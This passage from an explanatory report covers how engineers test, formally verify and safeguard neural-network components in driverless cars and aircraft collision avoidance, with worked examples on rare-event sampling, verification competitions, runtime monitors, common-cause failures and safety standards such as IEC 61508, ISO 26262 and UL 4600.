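| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

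On the test tracks, a real Lincoln drove on an empty road while its software received simulated vehicles, and the car braked and steered to avoid them.

To check the basic highway result, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in normal traffic. The car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests, and about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the crash rate, the types of crash and their severity, within the precision of the tests. Another way of training the traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on but led to an underestimate of the crash rate, so a *q* that produces many crashes does not necessarily give an accurate estimate.

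This is strong evidence that the shortcut gives the same answer as plain simulation, but both used the same model of normal traffic. The researchers varied the vehicles and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather. They justify applying the results to real roads by noting that they built the traffic model from recorded driving.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that dangerous events are hard to learn from because they are rare in a world with an enormous number of variables. A neural network learns by estimating, from each batch of examples, how to adjust its parameters. If only one example in a million contains useful information about danger, the rest add noise. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if training used only the dangerous examples.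 The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average. That is reasonable for training hostile traffic, but a car can learn a lot about safe driving from ordinary trips. Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes shows that rarity has not prevented learned systems from handling the more common dangers. Rarity better explains why the last few failures are so hard to remove.

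### From near misses to crashes

*Extreme value theory* is a branch of statistics that estimates events more extreme than any in the data. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Traffic researchers can use it to estimate crashes from near misses in a simulator or on the road.

They first choose a measure of closeness, such as the time gap between two road users who cross the same point, and a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. They then look at how far each near miss falls below the threshold. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is strict enough, the chance that a near miss falls short by more than *y* is approximately

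P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far below the threshold near misses typically fall, and the shape ξ describes how quickly extreme ones become rarer. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A crash is a gap of zero, so *y* is 1.5 seconds. If σ is 0.2 seconds, the result depends enormously on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,050,000 |
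| 0 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 |

The data have to determine both numbers. If the true shape is 0, then with 400 near misses the upper end of the 95% interval is about nine times the estimate, or 1 crash in 210 near misses. The theory adds little here, because the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 133 from 400 near misses without a crash, with no extrapolation. The theory is more useful with 4,000 near misses, when the extrapolated rate is accurate to within a factor of about two. Counting crashes directly would be less precise, because one would expect only two, and a count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.2 to 7.

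The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes late, but not for one that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all.

### Directing tests at dangerous data

Developers can also test a network without a simulated world by running it on the recorded images most likely to expose its mistakes. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, asked a language model to suggest conditions that make detecting pedestrians dangerous, such as darkness, glare, crowds and people hidden by vehicles. Hüger reviewed the list and weighted each condition by factors such as how severe and how common it is, then ranked 1,000 images from a car's front camera and selected the top 200 for testing.

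Of the selected images, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in one of the dangerous conditions, compared with 34.0% of 200 images chosen at random. The random figure was bound to be low because only 366 of the 1,000 images involved any of the conditions. Even if the detector missed someone in every one of those, a random selection would score about 37%. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the selected images, 87.3% compared with 95.5%. The selection gave engineers more failures to study for the same effort, but Hüger warns against reading the results as failure rates.

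The images also included only two night scenes and three with glare, and none of the glare images were in the final 200. A list of dangerous conditions shows engineers what data they still have to collect, but it cannot make up for the missing data. Hüger proposes that engineers report these gaps with the results.

Engineers can generate the missing scenes with a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a camera will show next, depending on what the car does. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, generates video from several cameras at once and lets engineers specify the weather, road layout and positions of other vehicles. An engineer could ask for a cyclist in low sun without building the scene by hand.

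Such a model is also a learned component, so the curse of rarity applies to it too. The recordings it learned from contain few crashes, and it may show convincing but physically wrong behaviour in the situations that matter. If the car and the world model have learned from the same fleet's recordings, they may also share blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure of the car and its test. A realistic video of a flooded road also does not show how often roads flood, so engineers still need *p* from another source to measure a failure rate.

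### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator can contain only situations that someone has modelled or recorded. Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers, and few engineers would have thought to simulate a pedestrian thrown into a car's path by another vehicle. A simulator that modelled only one car would have missed the backlog of unanswered requests that stranded Waymo's cars during San Francisco's power cut.

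Situations missing from a simulator can cause more deaths than all the situations it covers, and running more simulations would not reveal this. Suppose a simulator accurately predicts one death per billion miles from the situations it covers. If the car meets a situation outside the simulator once every 10 million miles, and one in ten of these is fatal, they cause one death per 100 million miles, ten times as many as the simulator predicts.

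Road driving can help to limit the simulation's omissions, because unforeseen situations are much more common than deaths. By the rule of three, 30 million miles without an unforeseen situation would support a claim that they arise no more than once in 10 million miles. A similar claim that deaths occur no more often than with human drivers would need about nine times as much driving. However, the developers would need a reliable way to recognise unforeseen situations, including those the car passed through without trouble.

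The calculated error does not include errors in the frequencies. If the engineers in the example of the child and the van had put each of the three real frequencies at half its true value, their estimate would be eight times too low, and the calculated error would still be 8%. Aviation has an advantage here, since Lee and colleagues could draw their two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar data from all of American airspace. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate models of other drivers can make a car look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

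The most direct check on a simulator is to compare its predicted crash rate with a real fleet's record. Feng and colleagues instead compared one simulation with another, as did Lee and colleagues when they noted that their results for ACAS X and TCAS agreed with earlier studies. Waymo's record now includes 183 injury crashes, enough to measure the injury rate to within about 15% and provide a useful test of a simulator's injury predictions. Its two fatal crashes are too few to distinguish a simulator that predicts one death over the same distance from one that predicts six, so a simulator that predicts injuries well could still be badly wrong about deaths.

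## Can proofs or independent safeguards rule out the worst failures?

Road tests and simulations only sample situations, so they can miss one that leads to disaster. A mathematical proof covers every case in a set, including cases nobody thought to test. An independent safeguard blocks a dangerous outcome whatever the learned component does. These methods can practically eliminate some severe failures, such as green lights for crossing traffic. They help much less when a car has to recognise people, because nobody can define a pedestrian precisely enough for a proof, and a safeguard that relies on the same cameras may miss the same people.

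### Proving a property of a network

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that, for every input in a set X, the network's output lies in a set Y.

Suppose a tiny network helps keep a car in its lane. Its input *x* is the car's position relative to the centre of the lane, from −1 metre on the left to 1 metre on the right. Two neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). A third adds them to give y = a + b, the size of the steering correction in degrees. Engineers want to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees, so X is all inputs from −1 to 1 and Y is all outputs up to 1.5.

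The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since *x* is at most 1, *a* lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for −*x*, so *b* also lies between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. It is loose because *y* could reach 2 only if the car were at both edges of the lane at once.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If *x* is positive or zero, *b* is 0. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0. In both cases *y* is at most 1, so the property holds for every input. *Branch and bound* repeats this on a larger scale. The program calculates bounds for a set of inputs and splits the set if the bounds are too loose to prove the property. It then drops the parts it has proved and splits the rest again.

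A program can also tighten the bounds without splitting, by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers. When *x* is between −1 and 1, *a* is never more than (x + 1)/2 and *b* is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and leaves y ≤ 1. In a large network the lines leave some slack at each layer, so the best programs combine them with splitting.

The main source of difficulty is the function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU. Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its value along, or off, giving zero. Once a solver has fixed the state of every neuron, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers solve easily. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

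Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. During the search, it lets some neurons break the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time. Only after repairing the same neuron five times does it split that neuron, trying its on and off states separately. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine the states of all the others.

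### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises turns rather than climbs and descents. Its developers used a table of more than 2 gigabytes that scores each possible piece of advice in each situation. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), and scores five options (no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right).

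These networks suit verification because engineers can describe a dangerous encounter with a few numbers. One property states that if the other aircraft is directly ahead, within a given range of positions and speeds, the network never recommends "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved that this property holds for all 42 networks it checked.

The same family of properties is still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs answered every question about these properties.

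| | Reluplex, 2017 | Three best programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (one property on one network) | 171 | 186 |
| Proved | 130 | 139 |
| Disproved by a counterexample | 36 | 47 |
| Unanswered | 5 | 0 |
| Computing time | about 10 days for those answered | at most 116 seconds each |

The sets of questions differ slightly and the later programs ran on better hardware, but the progress is plain.

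A counterexample does not always reveal a fault in the network. Of the 36 that Reluplex found, 35 broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be rated worst when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The researchers later decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The other one exposed a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

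Each of these proofs covers a single advisory, but whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues set out to verify separation over the full series in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*.

Accounts differ on whether any aircraft relies on such networks. Ladner and colleagues describe them as "used to issue turn advisories to aircraft", which suggests routine use, but Katz and colleagues call them an early prototype. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ACAS X estimates the situation every second and consults a table preloaded into the avionics. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* first proposed the network as a way to compress that table. A joint American and European committee had a standard for ACAS Xu on its agenda for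 approval in September 2020, according to the standards body RTCA (2021). Research such as *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* treats certifying a neural version as an unsolved problem, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that such networks cannot be certified for aircraft without exhaustive verification.

The evidence therefore suggests that the systems regulators have approved use tables, and that networks have been used only in research. It is not conclusive, because none of these documents lists what a particular certified unit contains.

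### What the best programs can verify

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verification programs. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and disproving 1,182. Its results vary a great deal between types of network:

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
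| Prediction of power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Recognition of traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The largest network gave the cleanest result, so the difficulty depends on more than network size. The size of the input set matters at least as much. When Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check whether an ACAS Xu network would give the same advice throughout a small region around one input, the check took six seconds. It took four hours for a region ten times as wide in every direction.

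Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. One competition network classified 57% of small photographs correctly, and researchers could prove that 35% of its answers were correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 3% of its range. Its 43% error rate would probably be too high for a driverless car.

The verification programs can also be wrong. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer. A program called ACT reported proving all 200 questions about a type of network called a vision transformer, while no other program reported proving more than 123. ACT may have been better at these questions, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Most cases with easily found counterexamples had been removed from the transformer questions, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

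Rounding adds to the uncertainty. On 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and the runner-up, Vibecheck, found violations of 17. Those results total 51, so the two programs must have disagreed at least once, yet neither lost points. This is probably because the organisers accept a violation that depends on a difference of less than 0.0001 in the network's output, but do not count the opposite answer as wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope that programs will eventually have to supply a written proof with each result. A small, separate checker could then confirm the proof, so engineers would not have to trust the large program that found it.

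### Why a pedestrian is hard to specify

An engineer can describe "an aircraft directly ahead" with ranges for five numbers. But a camera image contains thousands of numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations show a pedestrian, so the car needs a learned component to find one.

Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, that the network's answer for one correctly classified photograph stays the same when each pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. This is useful evidence that the network is stable around that photograph. But if a pedestrian in the photograph takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than the proof covers.

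One set of competition problems, meant to reflect real movement, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera shifts by around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by a four-thousandth of a degree. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but because the movements are so small, this is weak evidence about a camera on a moving car.

The changes that matter can also be of a different kind from those the proof covers. The National Academies describe a 2018 experiment in which stickers on a stop sign made a network read it as a speed limit sign. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so a proof that covers only small changes to every pixel would not apply.

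Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one competition benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four other numbers vary the surroundings. The verifier therefore handles only five inputs, and it checks whether the tested network's distance estimate matches the chosen distance. Of the 21 properties, the winner proved 8 and disproved 12. Even a complete set of proofs would apply only to scenes the generator can draw, and it may never draw a person under a car or a cyclist in front of a low sun.

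The power-flow networks are easier to specify because electrical engineers have equations for an acceptable result. For example, the power entering each point of the grid must equal the power leaving it, and no line may carry more than its limit. But the benchmark's designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they consider do not exactly match physical laws, so a correct proof can still describe a grid that differs from the real one.

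### A proof about following distance

Engineers can avoid the problem of pixels by proving something about a car's driving decisions instead of its vision. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published the best-known attempt, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, in 2017. The paper's rules cover following distance, distance to the side, right of way and places where the car's view is blocked. A car that always obeys them will never cause a crash, provided its assumptions about the world are true.

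The rule for following another car assumes the worst behaviour within stated limits. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car in front. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the greatest acceleration during that time. The car behind brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the car in front brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the car behind travels before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

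Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 45 miles an hour. The response time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A car that keeps this distance cannot hit the one in front as long as the assumptions hold. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 59 metres, so keeping 40 metres no longer rules out a collision.

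The formula also assumes correct perception. If the sensors put the car in front 45 metres away when it is 35, the software will calculate that the gap is safe. A correct distance rule would not have fixed the software's mistakes in two real crashes. Uber's test car in Arizona never correctly predicted Elaine Herzberg's path, and Cruise's robotaxi pulled over because its software had mistaken the type of crash.

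The word "responsibility" also limits the proof to crashes that the car itself causes. When another vehicle hits the car from behind, as in many of Waymo's injury crashes, the rules would usually hold the other driver responsible, but passengers can still be hurt.

Despite these limits, the approach removes a whole class of planning errors and makes engineers state their assumptions as numbers that a regulator can question. For perception, Mobileye proposes separate sensing systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each system could then meet a much easier target, provided the two seldom make the same mistake.

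### Containing a component that nobody has verified

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) argues that complex learned models cannot give the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. It recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. For some systems, engineers already have a more modest option. They can leave the network unverified and put a *runtime safeguard* around it, a simpler mechanism that they can verify.

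In the *simplex design*, a complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks the system's state. If the system approaches a point from which a simple, trusted controller could no longer bring it back to safety, the monitor switches to the simple controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s.

The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent the failure. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped truck, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car may travel 2 metres before the next check, and another 6 metres if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The monitor must switch when the truck is still 48 metres away. If it waits until the truck is 30 metres away, the car will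 hit the truck even if the backup controller works perfectly.

A *control barrier function* adjusts the learned controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. They then allow only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

so *h* may shrink quickly while it is large but must slow down as it approaches zero. To keep a car at least 5 metres from the stopped truck, *h* can be the gap minus 5 metres. The gap shrinks at the car's speed *v*, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × (gap − 5). With α at 0.25 per second, the car may drive at 20 metres per second when the gap is 85 metres, at 10 when it is 45, and at 5 when it is 25. If the learned controller asks for a higher speed, the safeguard passes on the highest one allowed.

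At 20 metres per second, keeping to this limit requires braking at 5 metres per second squared. If the tyres can't achieve that, as may happen on an icy road, the guarantee fails. The National Academies note that researchers have put guardrails from control theory around learned controllers, but that most robotics problems are too complex for these guardrails. Some researchers train a neural network to act as the barrier and then verify the network. In the 2026 competition, the tasks of this kind had only two to six variables, far fewer than a busy junction has. The winner proved 6 of the 12 barriers correct and found faults in the other 6.

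Another kind of safeguard checks for inputs that differ from the training data. The convoy monitor by Arshadizadeh and colleagues, for example, compares the red, green and blue values of a traffic-sign image with those of the training images. It treats the sign as unreliable if, for any of the three colours, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Three separate tests that each flag 1% of ordinary sign images would together flag up to 3%. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let more unusual images through. The method also works only if mistakes come with unusual images, which is often untrue. Waymo's cars drove past school buses because of a fault in how the software interpreted the traffic, and the buses may have looked normal.

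All these safeguards need information about the world. If a barrier function gets a truck's position from the same network that steers the car, it will fail whenever the network does not detect the truck. Uber's test car had a more independent safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off.

### The signal conflict monitor

Traffic signals provide one of the clearest examples of a good safeguard. In an American signal cabinet, a *conflict monitor* is separate from the controller that chooses the lights. A technician sets it up with a list of which signals may be green together. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. If two signals that may not be green together both stay green for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the lights flash until a technician resets the monitor.

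This works whether the fault comes from a neural network, a programming mistake or a short circuit, because the monitor checks only the result. The monitor has no learned component and is simple enough for engineers to test every pair of signals. With 16 signals, there are only 120 pairs.

The traffic signal monitor doesn't detect some dangers, such as a slow pedestrian who is still in the road when the lights change, or a driver who runs a red light after a long wait. Its advantage is that it can measure conflicting greens directly, as voltages on wires. A car has no equally reliable signal that a pedestrian is ahead, so its safeguards have to infer this from sensor data and can get it wrong.

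### How much a second safeguard adds

Suppose a signal controller produces conflicting green lights once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor fails to respond to one conflict in 1,000. If the two fail independently, dangerous failures occur once in 10 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Now suppose that 5% of the controller's failures also disable the monitor. A lightning strike could damage both, or one technician could give both the same wrong settings. If λ is the controller's failure rate, β the share of its failures that disable the monitor, and *q* the chance that the monitor otherwise fails, then

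dangerous failure rate = λ × (β + (1 − β)q)

The result is 10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 51 times the rate for independent failures. A region with 1,000 junctions would have a dangerous failure every eight days instead of every 14 months.

A better monitor would hardly help, as the last column of the table shows.

| Share of controller failures that disable the monitor | Dangerous failures per hour if the monitor otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 | Dangerous failures per hour if it otherwise misses 1 in a million |
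|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Once shared causes account for 1% of failures, making the monitor a thousand times more reliable reduces the danger by less than a tenth. Money is better spent on separating the two devices, for example by using different power supplies, vendors and people to set them up. In Britain's 2023 flight-planning failure, the share of failures with a common cause (β) was 100%, because the backup used the same faulty logic.

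Shared conditions can make a system and its safeguard fail together even when neither damages the other. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather but one in 10 in thick fog, and one encounter in 100 happens in fog. Suppose also that, in any given weather, the two sensors fail independently. On average, each misses about one pedestrian in 900. Multiplying the averages suggests that both will miss the same person about once in 830,000 encounters. But both will miss one pedestrian in 100 in fog, so the true figure across all weather is about one in 10,000, which is 83 times as often. A radar, which fog affects much less, would be a better partner for the camera than a second sensor that relies on light.

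It is hard to measure β. By the rule of three, directly showing a dangerous failure rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 30 million hours without such a failure. The engineers could instead try to show that the monitor stops at least 999 in 1,000 real conflicts, which takes about 3,000 conflicts without a miss. But at one conflict in 10,000 hours, collecting 3,000 of them also takes 30 million hours, so dividing the system into two parts saves no testing time.

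Engineers can create 3,000 conflicts on a test bench in a day or so. The results are good evidence about *q* but poor evidence about β, because the bench does not reproduce lightning strikes or technicians' mistakes. The saving therefore has to come from an argument about the design. That argument is strong for a conflict monitor, which uses separate hardware, measures something different and runs no learned software. The argument for independence is much weaker for two neural networks that both interpret camera images.

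### When stopping is dangerous

A safeguard needs a safe state to put the system into. For a traffic signal, this is flashing lights, which slow traffic but tell drivers to take care. For a car, it is usually a stop, but stopping is dangerous in the fast lane of a freeway or on a railway crossing.

Suppose a safeguard prevents one crash in a million hours of driving but also stops the car needlessly once in 10,000 hours. It makes 100 needless stops for each crash it prevents. On city streets, if one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a crash, those 100 stops cause 0.1 crashes, and the safeguard is well worth having. On the freeway, if one in 50 leads to a crash, they cause two, and the safeguard does more harm than good. Its makers would then have to reduce false alarms or give the car a safer response than stopping.

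Stopping can also be safe for one vehicle but harmful when a whole fleet does it. Carchidi describes Waymo cars freezing in San Francisco's streets with their hazard lights on. Similarly, a relay that disconnects an overloaded power line protects that line but moves its load onto others, which may then overload.

Aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a collision-avoidance system has to choose a manoeuvre. A climb away from one aircraft can lead towards another, as in some of the failures that adaptive stress testing found in ACAS X. A simple backup could not rely on the same action in every case, which is one reason the system needs such a large table.

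Car makers can give the backup more options, such as slowing down in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving to the next exit. These are often safer than an immediate stop, but they require more of the backup. To reach an exit a mile away, for example, it must detect its surroundings and steer for another minute or two. A backup that can do this is likely to share more sensors and software with the system that has just failed, and it is much harder to verify than a controller that only applies the brakes.

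## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Engineers who have built a neural network, a monitor and a backup still have to show that the combination is safe enough. Safety standards describe the evidence they should produce, and regulators decide whether to accept it. The older standards start by setting the highest tolerable failure rate for a given harm. Engineers can rarely show by measurement that software meets this limit, and doing so is even harder for learned components.

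### Target rates

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508 in 1998. It is a general standard for electronic systems with safety functions, such as closing a valve or stopping a machine, and several industries have built their own standards on it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the failure limits for its four *safety integrity levels*:

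| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for a function needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the safety integrity level based on the hazard. Suppose a dangerous state would arise once a year, and the owner can tolerate one accident every 200 years. The safety function can then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which is level 2. The signal conflict monitor that misses one conflict in 1,000 is also just within level 2. Many railway signalling functions are at level 4, although some other industries exclude that level as unrealistic.

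Civil aviation has a similar scale. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on a rule for large aircraft, allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Such a failure significantly raises the crew's workload or may injure passengers. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill a few people, and once in a billion hours for a "catastrophic" one, which would kill more and usually destroy the aircraft.

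The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Rule-makers assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so the limit for each was 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The rule also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Failures of two networks trained on the same images would probably count as one, so a manufacturer could not present either network as the other's backup.

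### Why developers' methods stand in for a measured rate

Software faults are systematic, and no test can last long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Lundteigen notes that calculated failure rates do not cover every type of failure. A safety integrity level therefore also sets how strict the requirements are for design, programming, procedures and tools.

Aviation does the same under the name *development assurance*. DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, has five levels. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, which is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 at Level D, which is for minor failures. Among other things, they write down what the software must do, link every requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code thoroughly.

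Nobody has shown that software that meets the 71 objectives fails only once in a billion hours. The main evidence for the method is the good safety record of airliners that rely on such software. The method also works only if the developers have correctly judged how severe a failure would be. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded as designed to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had rated the hazard below catastrophic, so the ban on catastrophic single failures did not stop the design.

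Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond correctly and quickly. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. Manufacturers are allowed to assume that the crew will correct a failure if its signs are recognisable and the response does not overload the crew. Since a 2020 act of Congress, however, they have had to document the response times more clearly. A network's wrong advice may give no recognisable sign, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people would often follow it.

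### Which assumptions learned components break

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the committee writing aviation's first standard for machine learning, describes the difficulty of tracing a neural network's design to its requirements. In conventional engineering, people design software that others can understand, and they can trace each piece of code to a requirement. A training procedure produces a network's detailed design, and nobody can trace it that way. For a requirement such as "detect pedestrians in the rain", an auditor can find the lines of an ordinary program that deal with rain, but no particular group of a network's million weights does so.

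Code coverage also loses its meaning for learned systems. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For "if the gap is short and the truck has stopped, brake", three tests meet the level A requirement: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

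The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so processing a single photograph can execute nearly every line. A network trained without images of pedestrians would get the same code coverage score as one that always detects them. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead, but a high count does not show that the network's answers are right.

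Programmers working on ordinary software can change one part of a program and focus new tests on that part. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so developers cannot tell from the weights which old test results still hold.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, does little to address these problems. It recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above, and gives no method for showing that a trained network is safe enough.

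### What the newer standards ask about rare failures

Car makers have used ISO 26262 since 2011. It covers harm caused by malfunctioning electronics, and grades each hazard by how severe it is, how often a car is in the relevant situation, and whether the driver could still prevent harm. If nobody is at the wheel, the last factor can't lower the grade. At the strictest level, the standard requires that random hardware failures cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. Like the older standards, it sets no such figure for software.

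A car can also hurt people without malfunctioning, for example because its designers did not allow for jaywalkers, as happened at Uber. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases. Under this standard, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether anyone has identified them yet. For known unsafe scenarios, they improve the car or restrict where it drives. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios with long road tests and varied simulations, and keep looking once the car is on sale.

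The standard requires developers to set and justify their own limit on the remaining risk. They can estimate how often new types of situation will still appear using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose test cars drive 10 million miles, and engineers list every type of situation that the design did not cover. If 40 types appeared exactly once, new types are still appearing at a rate of about 40 per 10 million miles, or one every 250,000 miles. The estimate does not show how dangerous the next one will be.

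ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to learned components. ISO designed it for use with ISO 26262, and its requirements cover the choice of data, training, testing and monitoring in service. Developers have to derive the network's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole car, so high average accuracy is not enough.

The American standard UL 4600 applies to the whole autonomous vehicle. Its central requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The standard lists many things to consider, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. They must also choose indicators that would reveal false assumptions in the safety case. For example, if the argument assumes that a car misses one stop sign in a million, developers have to count how many signs their cars miss on the road. A higher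 rate would undermine the safety case even if no car had crashed.

For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. TR 5469 only describes options, but its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, those requirements will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI tools that help design safety functions.

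The next edition of IEC 61508 will depend on that successor. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* applies the standard to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It also allows safety integrity levels to apply to the hardware that runs any class of AI. A chip could therefore meet safety integrity level 3 while running a network that nobody had shown to meet any level.

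Aviation's upcoming standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, has the clearest limits. The August 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, which excludes the reinforcement learning used in many experimental traffic lights. It also excludes anything above level C, or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. In an aircraft, level C corresponds to major failures, and the levels above it correspond to failures that can kill people.

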